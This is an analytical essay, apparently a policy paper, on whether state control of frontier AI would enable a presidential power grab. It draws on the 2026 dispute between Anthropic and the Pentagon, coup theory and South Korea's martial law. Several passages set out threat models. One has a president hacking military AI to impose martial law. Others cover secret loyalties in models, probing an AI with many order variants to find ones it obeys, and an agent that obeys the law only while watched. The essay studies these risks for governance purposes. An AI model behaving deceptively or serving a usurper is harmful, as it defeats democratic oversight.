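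AI can also make resistance more dangerous, because a government could use it to punish far more opponents than its human staff can handle. In the game where the ruler takes 3 from each group, raising the penalty for resisting from 1 to 2 means that each group must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will resist too, up from one-third. If the penalty reaches 3, neither group will resist, even if it is certain that the other will.

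AI could make it easier or harder for citizens to coordinate against a ruler. A ruler could use it to find organizers early, or to send each group false messages suggesting that the other has given in. But citizens could use it to document abuses, translate between communities and check official claims. Much depends on whether citizens have systems about as good as the ruler's.

Finally, joint resistance might stop working. Weingast's ruler loses office if both groups resist, presumably because he cannot run the country against them. If machines let him survive joint resistance half the time, each group again needs to be more than two-thirds sure of the other, even at the original cost. If he survives more than two-thirds of the time, resisting is no longer worthwhile. We can't tell from the model when AI will reach that point, but the timing depends heavily on whether soldiers can still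 refuse orders.

### Whether a state can still police an AI company

The first step of the asymmetry argument also needs testing. The state can arrest an executive or cut off a data centre's electricity without understanding the model, but it has to know when to act, be willing to accept the consequences, and still have forces that obey it.

The US government already has difficulty knowing when to act. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, warn that AI companies may not disclose what their internal models can do, which leaves the government unsure how capable the most advanced models are. They also report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and hospitals from hackers, lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people. In May 2026 the agency planned to hire back a little over 300.

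The difference in money is much larger. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives outside researchers computing power. That program is a small part of what the government spends on AI, so the ratio exaggerates the gap. Still, the government provided about a tenth of the $32 billion in nondefence AI research funding that a national commission had called for by fiscal 2026.

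Nationalization would be an expensive way to catch up. *Soft Nationalization* puts private funding of the frontier AI industry at more than $1 trillion and the number of people involved in the tens of thousands, which makes the industry very different from early nuclear research.

A government can learn a lot about AI companies without owning them. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose using the president's existing power under the Defense Production Act to survey developers every quarter, including about models they use only internally. The answers would help the state enforce its rules, but the government could keep them confidential. Unless Congress also had access, the president would know much more than the people meant to restrain him.

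Speed is a harder problem, and antitrust law is especially slow. The US government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. It sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge decided on remedies in September 2025. ChatGPT did not exist when that case began, but by the end the judge had to consider whether AI chatbots could compete with Google. If automated research speeds up progress as much as Davidson thinks possible, a company could gain a decisive lead before the first hearing.

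Antitrust law is slow, but it is mainly meant to stop a company from becoming too dominant. The state has quicker ways to respond to an attempted coup, including arrests and emergency court orders. It can also put pressure on a company without waiting for a court, as it did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The slowness of antitrust is therefore most worrying when a company gains power gradually and breaks no criminal law until it is very hard to resist.

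Officials who know enough to restrain an AI company could still be unwilling to act if the government depends on it. In June 2025, after President Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Elon Musk's companies, Musk said SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, so the episode doesn't show that SpaceX could have forced the government to back down. Dependence on an AI company could be much more serious if its models ran tax collection, hospitals and military planning. The state could reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers and making sure it can switch between them.

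Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want, because they care about it more than the public does. An industry's expertise can have a similar effect without corruption. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the engineers. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

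An AI regulator could depend on companies even more heavily. It might hire their former staff, use their tests and ask their models to analyse the results. A company could then influence decisions through advice that looks neutral, as Apex AI does in the Project Fortress story. Regulators and companies could also grow closer for good reasons. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president bring developers together to agree, for example, not to release certain dangerous models, and gives those developers a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first consult the head of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Such an agreement might prevent a reckless release, but the companies would also be making policy with the officials who regulate them.

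Having several enforcers limits the damage when a company captures one of them. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. An AI company that has captured one federal agency still faces courts, Congress, state attorneys general and foreign governments. Capturing the president is much worse, because he can restrain federal prosecutors and may want the company's help for himself. The two would then be partners, and the company would face little outside enforcement from Washington.

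### When the argument holds and when it reverses

The asymmetry argument holds only while AI is powerful enough to free a president from his allies but not powerful enough to free a company from the state. Such a period probably exists, because a president starts with an army and a company does not. In the example where governing takes 60 percent of all power, a president who directs the AI becomes impossible to replace once AI accounts for about 14 percent of all power, while a single company that owns all the AI reaches that position only at 40 percent. Between those points, putting the AI under state control removes a restraint that still works.

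The government could lose its ability to restrain an AI company early if the company captures the officials who oversee it, if the government comes to depend on it, or if the army's machines are secretly loyal to it. Any of these would give the company more power than its own AI provides. If this happens while courts, legislators and officers can still restrain a president, the argument favors state control, because AI would move from a company that the government can no longer police to a president whom others in government still can.

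Above 60 percent in the same example, whoever directs the AI can rule alone, so a company chief no longer has to fear the police and a president no longer has to fear his allies. Neither the outside enforcer nor the restraints in Weingast's and Svolik's models would help at that stage, unless people had already built limits into the AI or divided control over it.

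## What happened when the US government pressed AI companies in 2026

Nationalization removes a restraint on a president only if private AI companies can refuse him and stay in business. There was little evidence on whether they could until 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its AI and the government tried to make it accept them. Anthropic kept its restrictions and grew quickly, but the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors.

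### The two uses Anthropic refused

US military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time this caused no trouble. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), noting that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, with both restrictions in place.

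In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

Both refused uses could help someone seize power, since autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and surveillance could expose a president's opponents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in a January essay about "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. In the negotiations, though, he objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, an objection that will weaken as models improve. His objection to surveillance should last longer, because he argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law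 was not written to address.

The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms or switch off a model it had delivered. An official who broke the restrictions would therefore have faced a greater risk from a whistleblower than from Anthropic.

### Hegseth's ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

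Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the government would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

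The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act's reach depends on exactly what the government demands.

| Demand | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Information about a company's models | President Biden used this power in an order that the government has since rescinded |
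| Service ahead of other customers | Well established, and the government regularly uses it for defence purchases, including software |
| Acceptance of an unwanted contract, or control over who gets a product | The wording is broad but largely untested. Presidents used it to ration metals in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic |
| Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions | Contested, with the wording arguably favouring the government |
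| A version of Claude retrained to remove its safeguards | Contested, and harder for the government to defend |

The argument is over whether contractual restrictions are part of the product. The government could say that it wants the same Claude on different terms, and the Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the regulations, a company can normally reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

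A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein adds that courts are sceptical when the government claims vast powers from ambiguous laws, and that forcing a company to train a model against its own values might violate its First Amendment right to free speech. Whether the government can force retraining is unsettled, and it matters a great deal for a seizure of power, because a model without contractual restrictions still has whatever refusals its developer trained into it. A president who wanted AI loyal to himself would probably have to demand retraining, where his powers under the Act are most doubtful.

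But Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Defying an order under the Act can be a crime. Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days.

Nobody tested any of this. Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years beyond September 2026. Each renewal gives Congress a chance to decide whether a president can order a company to retrain its AI.

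### The designation and the two lawsuits

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

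Agencies began to comply that day, but Hegseth did not make the formal determination that the law requires until March 3. The next morning, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Losing the Pentagon agreement would not have hurt Anthropic much. It was worth at most about $100 million a year, and by May the company's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion, according to Lichtenberg. The ban on dealing with military contractors was far more serious, because many large companies do some work for the armed forces. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company said it could lose billions of dollars in 2026.

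Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on March 26, less than a month after Trump's order. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to a model after delivering it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

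The D.C. Circuit appeals court was much more deferential to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation. It compared a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the prospect of judges managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld that designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail.

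On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

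At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own information systems and stop contractors from building it into them. Under Lin's ruling, the government could not ban Claude from every federal agency or stop contractors from using it in unrelated work. It could lawfully replace Anthropic as a supplier, but it had not found a lawful way to make the company change its terms.

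Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly, so a company can evidently refuse a president and survive. But from the end of March, a court order protected most of its business. A company without that protection, or with less money to last until a court granted it, might have given in.

### What the other developers accepted

By the time of Hegseth's ultimatum, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose", the same terms OpenAI and xAI had accepted, according to Transformer.

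An "any lawful use" clause restrains a government only as much as the law does. In classified work, the executive's lawyers will usually decide first what is lawful, and outsiders may never learn of their decision. On paper, the clause would bar the use of AI in an openly illegal coup. It would do much less against democratic backsliding, because a leader could use AI lawfully at nearly every step.

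OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" as well. Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he wrote the memo on the day OpenAI, a rival, took business from his company.

In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity. Google's April deal then angered some of its AI researchers, who had not expected it. OpenAI's staff were able to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023 because everyone knew about his dismissal and could threaten to leave before it was final. Employees have much less influence over a contract they hear about after their company has signed it.

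Meanwhile, the White House was drafting a memorandum on AI and national security directing agencies to use several suppliers. This would make the government less dependent on any one company, but it would also make a refusal like Anthropic's less disruptive to the government, because agencies would already be using another company's model.

### The request about Mythos

Also in late April, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. Officials seem to have worried about who might get hold of it. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government.

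The request had no specific legal authority behind it, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. Shakeel Hashim thought the government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already bad relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

A request is harder to resist than Hegseth's designation in one respect, because it gives a court very little to review. The designation was a formal decision with a written justification, which a judge eventually found inadequate. If companies usually go along with requests because they fear something worse, a president can influence who gets powerful AI without having to defend his reasons to anyone.

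The concern about computing power has received too little attention. Limiting other customers' use of a model so that the government has enough computing power for its own use is a mild form of exclusive access, even if nobody intends that. The National Security Agency was already testing Mythos at the time.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that made the practice somewhat more regular. It asked developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release, but did not require them to.

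### The talks about equity stakes

The government also considered becoming a part-owner of the companies, an idea that came partly from the companies themselves. Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials, and in April he proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in AI's profits.

On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time tax of 50 percent of the largest AI companies' stock, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends and give Americans votes and seats on the companies' boards. Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea a partnership. That morning David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had objected that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way.

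Half of a company's voting shares would be nearly enough to replace its board, while the 5 percent that Altman reportedly floated would not. With a stake that large, a president who could direct the fund's votes might have settled the dispute with Anthropic by replacing directors, without needing the Defense Production Act or a supply-chain designation. Sanders wants the public to have those votes, so the rules for casting them would matter as much as the size of the fund.

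Even a small stake could make the government a weaker enforcer, because it would lose money whenever it punished the company. A company that needs public money also finds it hard to refuse the government's terms. Lichtenberg notes that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029.

The talks had not given the government control of any frontier developer by December.

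### Whether a company should be able to refuse

People who fear an executive coup can reasonably see Anthropic's refusal as a check that nationalization would remove. If the state had owned Claude, Amodei would have been a subordinate official, and Hegseth could have overruled him or had him replaced. Amodei would also have had a weaker claim to free speech, because American courts let the government restrict its employees' speech more than the public's. Lin held that this test, which is more lenient toward the government, did not apply to Anthropic because the government had acted as a sovereign and not merely as a customer, though she thought the company would win under either test.

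The lawsuit also made the government explain itself. It made public Michael's emails and the four-page memorandum that contained the government's entire case against Anthropic. A dispute inside a state laboratory might well never have become public.

Hegseth saw the same refusal as an attempt by "unelected tech executives" to gain a veto over military operations. His objection has merit even without the rhetoric, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change what the armed forces are allowed to do, but neither chose Amodei. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. Still, a commander who had to call a supplier during a battle would have a legitimate complaint,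 and so would voters if a company chief refused to serve a president merely out of personal dislike.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, or for Congress to write the rules for military AI, as Rozenshtein recommends, but not a good reason to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Cato Institute fellow Jennifer Huddleston warned that blacklisting one company would show many others what the government was willing to do to them.

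The Pentagon's argument about safety was better. It feared that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude's behaviour before delivering it, a risk close to what others call a secret loyalty. But the government conceded that this risk was no greater with Claude than with any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If the fear is justified, it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic, and better testing would address it more directly than excluding one supplier.

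The two views of the refusal are compatible, because someone can think a company has no right to set military policy and still be glad that a president cannot get everything he wants from the company.

### What rival suppliers make hard to judge

Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other vendors. The episode therefore provides little evidence about what a government would do if every developer refused, or if only one company had the capability it wanted. In either case, the government would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act, and courts might be more willing to allow it.

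The government's response to Mythos is weak evidence about the second case. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model. The NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using it around then. The government seems to have become friendlier once Anthropic had something its rivals lacked, although Lin had also suspended the ban by then. If a technical lead gives a company this much bargaining power, the company best able to refuse a president may also be the one whose insiders pose the greatest risk of seizing power themselves.

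Competition makes it harder to withhold AI from a president, because he needs only one company to agree. Suppose four developers each have an 80 percent chance of refusing an illegitimate demand. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is only about 41 percent. Rivals may still be very useful for exposing one another's hidden loyalties.

The Pentagon also demanded much less in 2026 than a usurper would. It asked for lawful uses of existing models, and OpenAI, Google and xAI could agree without believing that they were helping anyone seize power. No "any lawful use" contract would cover a president's demand that they train AI to obey him even against the law. The companies' executives and staff would have much stronger reasons to refuse that demand, and judges would find it harder to defer to him if they learned of it in time.

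## Whether the chain of command still restrains leaders when AI replaces people

If companies and judges fail to stop a president from seizing power, the people he orders to carry out the seizure are the last who can. In arguing for state control, Aschenbrenner relies on old institutions, including generals who refuse illegal orders. Officers and officials have often refused such orders, but a single refusal has rarely been enough to stop a seizure of power.

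### How refusal works among people

American soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly illegal ones. Military courts presume that an order is lawful, so refusing one carries a large personal risk, and a soldier who is considering it has a strong interest in knowing what others will do.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on interviews with people who took part in Ghana's coups to explain why coups succeed or fail. He argues that most soldiers want to avoid shooting at each other and ending up on the losing side, so each supports whichever side he expects the others to support. The winner is therefore not necessarily the stronger side or the one most officers prefer. Plotters seize radio stations because announcing that the coup has succeeded can make it succeed, if enough officers believe the broadcast. Generals can also shape expectations through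 the ordinary chain of command, which helps explain why their coups succeed more often than those of junior officers.

The theory also explains why coups are rare in established democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and, as Davidson and colleagues note, expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter therefore has trouble recruiting even one supporter, because each soldier expects the others to refuse.

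Civilian officials can also refuse. On October 20, 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding Nixon's White House tapes. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening.

Nixon therefore got Cox fired within hours, even though the top two officials at the Justice Department refused to do it. He still lost, because their refusals became public. Within days he had agreed to hand over tapes and the House was moving towards impeachment. A new prosecutor took over Cox's work, and Nixon resigned less than ten months later. If Richardson and Ruckelshaus had refused in secret, Bork's compliance might have been all Nixon needed.

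### South Korea's six hours of martial law

The best recent test came in South Korea, a rich democracy with a large conscript army. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on December 3, 2024. His decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Special forces flew to the Assembly by helicopter while police blocked its gates.

The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly asks him to, so Yoon had to prevent a vote. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the command that defends Seoul, testified that he received a similar order and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly.

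Few soldiers refused Yoon's orders outright. They went where he sent them, and some broke windows to get into the National Assembly, but they moved slowly and didn't use their weapons. Meanwhile, lawmakers got past a blockade that *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) describes as made up of heavily armed soldiers and police. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Yoon's cabinet lifted it before dawn, about six hours after it began. When the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, it credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly.

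Yoon's other orders met less resistance. In October 2024 the military flew drones to Pyongyang. An appeals court found that Yoon had approved the flights to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). The people launching the drones presumably thought they were carrying out a secret operation against an enemy, so they had much less reason to refuse than soldiers ordered to drag out members of parliament. After his impeachment, Yoon also used presidential guards to resist arrest, and at first they kept the police out.

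The courts have punished former president Yoon severely. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for, among other things, bypassing his cabinet and using the guards against the police. Kim reports that Yoon had appealed the life sentence he received in February for leading the insurrection. On December 4 the appeals court cut his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) notes that he was the first sitting South Korean president to face arrest and indictment.

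The case supports Aschenbrenner, since a president gave illegal orders and lost. But he lost largely because his forces hesitated for a few hours. A force that carried out its first order promptly would have sealed the building before 190 people could get inside.

### Who can stop a nuclear launch

Advocates of state control often compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons, which the US government has controlled for eighty years without a general or a contractor using one on his own authority. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, applies the comparison to the software that will direct drones in battle. The analysts think this software is too important to leave to a private company, where a chief executive's decision could affect it.

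The US president alone can order a nuclear launch. He would normally consult the defense secretary and senior commanders, but he doesn't need their agreement or Congress's. He proves his identity with a code, and officers at the Pentagon or a backup command post send the order to the crews. Land-based missiles could leave their silos within minutes.

The system is very good at stopping anyone else from launching. Many weapons cannot be armed without codes that their crews do not hold, and no missile officer can launch alone. But the system is also built so that a few refusals won't prevent a launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, explained that five two-person crews control each squadron of fifty missiles, and that any two crews can fire them all, even if the other three refuse.

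General John Hyten, who then led US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would reject an illegal order and offer the president lawful alternatives. The same month Robert Kehler, who had led the command until 2013, told a Senate committee that officers do not follow orders blindly. When asked what would happen if the president insisted, he said he did not know. A president could try to replace an officer who refused. Nixon did something similar in 1973, when the two most senior Justice Department officials refused to fire the Watergate special prosecutor and he turned to the third, Robert Bork, who did it.

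In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a nuclear missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

Nuclear command is therefore good evidence that a state can keep a dangerous technology away from rogue subordinates, including someone like the fictional Nathan Reeves. It offers very little evidence that a state can restrain its own leader, because the system's designers deliberately gave nobody a veto over the president. No president has abused the power since 1945, but nuclear weapons are almost useless for taking over one's own country. A president can't use them to arrest a judge or keep lawmakers out of a building, and AI could help with both.

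The justification for giving a president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that there might be only minutes to respond to an attack. Military planners could easily make the same argument for giving one person command of military AI. A government that did so would have a force that reliably obeys that person, which is close to the definition of singular loyalty.

### What changes when the force is AI

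Armies still need many people, even for drone strikes. According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions in Ukraine, but a small attack drone typically takes three to six people to operate, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to strike. Nobody has yet fielded drones that can carry out a whole mission without human operators, though Russia has come closest. For now, a drone strike usually depends on several people who could refuse, but Russia and Ukraine both have a strong military reason to reduce that number.

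Software that replaces soldiers would not refuse illegal orders by default. Davidson and colleagues note that designers build today's military AI only to follow instructions and rely on human operators to make sure those instructions are legal. To prevent a coup, an autonomous system would have to judge legality itself and sometimes refuse an order that a military leader insisted was lawful. Commanders may understandably dislike this, so an army in a hurry might leave unsettled whether its AI should put the law or the head of state first.

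Such a machine might refuse a blunt request to arrest the legislature, but a president could use AI advisers to find a legal argument that the machine would accept, perhaps a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. He could also lie to it about recent events. An AI system usually has less information about the situation than a soldier with a phone and a family in the city, so it may be easier to fool. Yoon's drone operation worked on people in roughly this way.

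With a copy of the army's AI, the president could also test thousands of versions of an order in private and act only once he knew which ones it would obey. A plotter today has to sound out officers one at a time, and any of them may report him. Testing the AI first would remove most of the uncertainty that, in Singh's theory, makes coups dangerous to attempt.

Copies of one model also don't decide independently. Suppose ten human commanders each have a 10 percent chance of refusing an order. If they decide independently, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one refuses, and others may follow. If all ten units run the same model and it has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal is only 10 percent. A model trained to refuse reliably would reverse the advantage, because it would stop all ten units at once, which almost never happens in human armies. Either way,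 the decision shifts from many people at the time of the order to whoever trained the model months earlier.

Even well-trained machines can be hacked. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a government centralizes AI development and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, but the president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking tools for themselves. The army gradually replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature blocks the president's plans, he hacks many of his own military's systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Hacking lets him bypass the army's command rules, however good they are.

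That scenario requires a large lead in hacking and an army whose systems share the same weaknesses. Both are more likely if one project's AI designed most of the equipment. The researchers propose using the best hacking AI, with several people watching, to repair the army's defences before anyone can use that AI to attack.

### Machines that refuse

AI that obeys the law even against its user's wishes is the most direct substitute for a soldier's conscience. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves and that developers should design agents to comply. It contrasts these agents with AI "henchmen", which would break the law for whoever they served. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify this compliance before giving agents any official power.

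This would put the law above the commander, a ranking that a rushed army might leave unspecified. It would also hold machines to no higher standard than armies already set for soldiers. But the law is often unclear when it matters most. South Korea's president can legally declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had misused that power. An AI soldier would have had to decide whether to obey on the night of the declaration, probably on advice from the president's lawyers.

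A narrower rule, against obstructing the legislature, would have been enough. The Assembly can vote to end even valid martial law, so a machine following that rule would not have had to assess whether the declaration was lawful. Such rules resemble Weingast's bright lines and are probably easier to test in advance than a general duty to obey the law.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the legal side of the proposal is workable but doubts that developers can make compliance last. A capable agent might follow the law while people are testing it and stop once oversight weakens. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. Davidson and colleagues give the example of inserting a secret loyalty, which they think needs a separate prohibition.

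Anthropic included such a prohibition in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude must never help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, and this is one of a few absolute rules that no instruction can override. Under the constitution, Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that usurpers have historically needed, and should refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts or elections can still check it, and how much they are hiding.

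This goes further than obeying the law, because it could apply even to a legal power grab. It also gives a company's document considerable influence over what counts as legitimate, which people who share Hegseth's objection to corporate vetoes will dislike.

The constitution may not govern a military version of Claude, because it covers models for general use and Anthropic says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Even where it applies, Claude should stop helping the people in charge of it if they are acting illegitimately, but should not deceive them, sabotage their work or prevent them from retraining it. There are good safety reasons for this, since an AI that fights its overseers whenever it thinks they are wrong would be dangerous in other ways. But a president who controls the training could respond to a refusal by having engineers retrain Claude to comply.

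For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup. The Saturday Night Massacre suggests that such alerts matter. Richardson's refusal protected the investigation because the whole country learned of it, whereas if an AI refuses quietly, the president may simply replace it. A sensible compromise would be to choose the recipients in advance, such as a court and members of both parties in Congress, so that the AI does not have to decide whom to trust.

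### Several approvers and separate commands

The other substitutes keep people in the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues propose that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, as they do now, or require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto the orders.

Approvers offer little protection if the president can dismiss them and appoint others, as Nixon showed in a single evening. They would need fixed terms, or a waiting period before a replacement could approve anything. A president would probably also argue that Congress cannot make the commander-in-chief ask permission to give a military order. The proposal would be easier to defend if it applied only to AI forces used inside the country, where a response within minutes is less necessary.

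Separate units under separate officers would preserve some of the uncertainty Singh describes, particularly if the units used AI from different developers. A president who had secured one force would still have to worry about the others.

The Pentagon is moving towards more central control for ordinary military reasons. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and should begin operating by October 1, 2027. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* already makes a separate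 office the single integrator for all unmanned and autonomous programs.

This does not necessarily put every drone under one officer, because each service will also set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). How much protection this provides depends on whether the components can operate without headquarters and whether they use the same software. CSIS criticizes the services for each building their own system for directing forces, and recommends one that works across all of them. A shared system would make the military more effective, but whoever controlled it could direct or disable every service's machines.

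US policy does not currently require a person to approve each use of force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It permits such weapons if they pass a review and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the national security memorandum that the White House had been drafting during its dispute with Anthropic, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. The group argues on grounds of military effectiveness, but such a law would also keep people in positions where they could refuse an order.

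### Who can rewrite the safeguards

None of these substitutes helps much if the person it restrains can remove it. State ownership of AI developers would greatly affect the rules inside the model but would affect the rules about command much less, because the army belongs to the state either way.

| Safeguard | Who can change it if companies own the AI | Who can change it if the state owns the AI |
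|---|---|---|
| AI trained to follow the law | The developer, unless a statute requires it. The government can ask for something else or change supplier | The project's director, on the president's orders, unless a statute requires it |
| Developers' rules against helping to seize power | The developer, at any time. A president needs its consent or a court's help | The project's director, on the president's orders |
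| Several approvers for military orders | The Pentagon if it is only a policy, Congress if it is law | The same |
| Separate units under separate officers | Mostly the Pentagon, within limits that Congress sets | The same, but all the units may have to use the state's AI |

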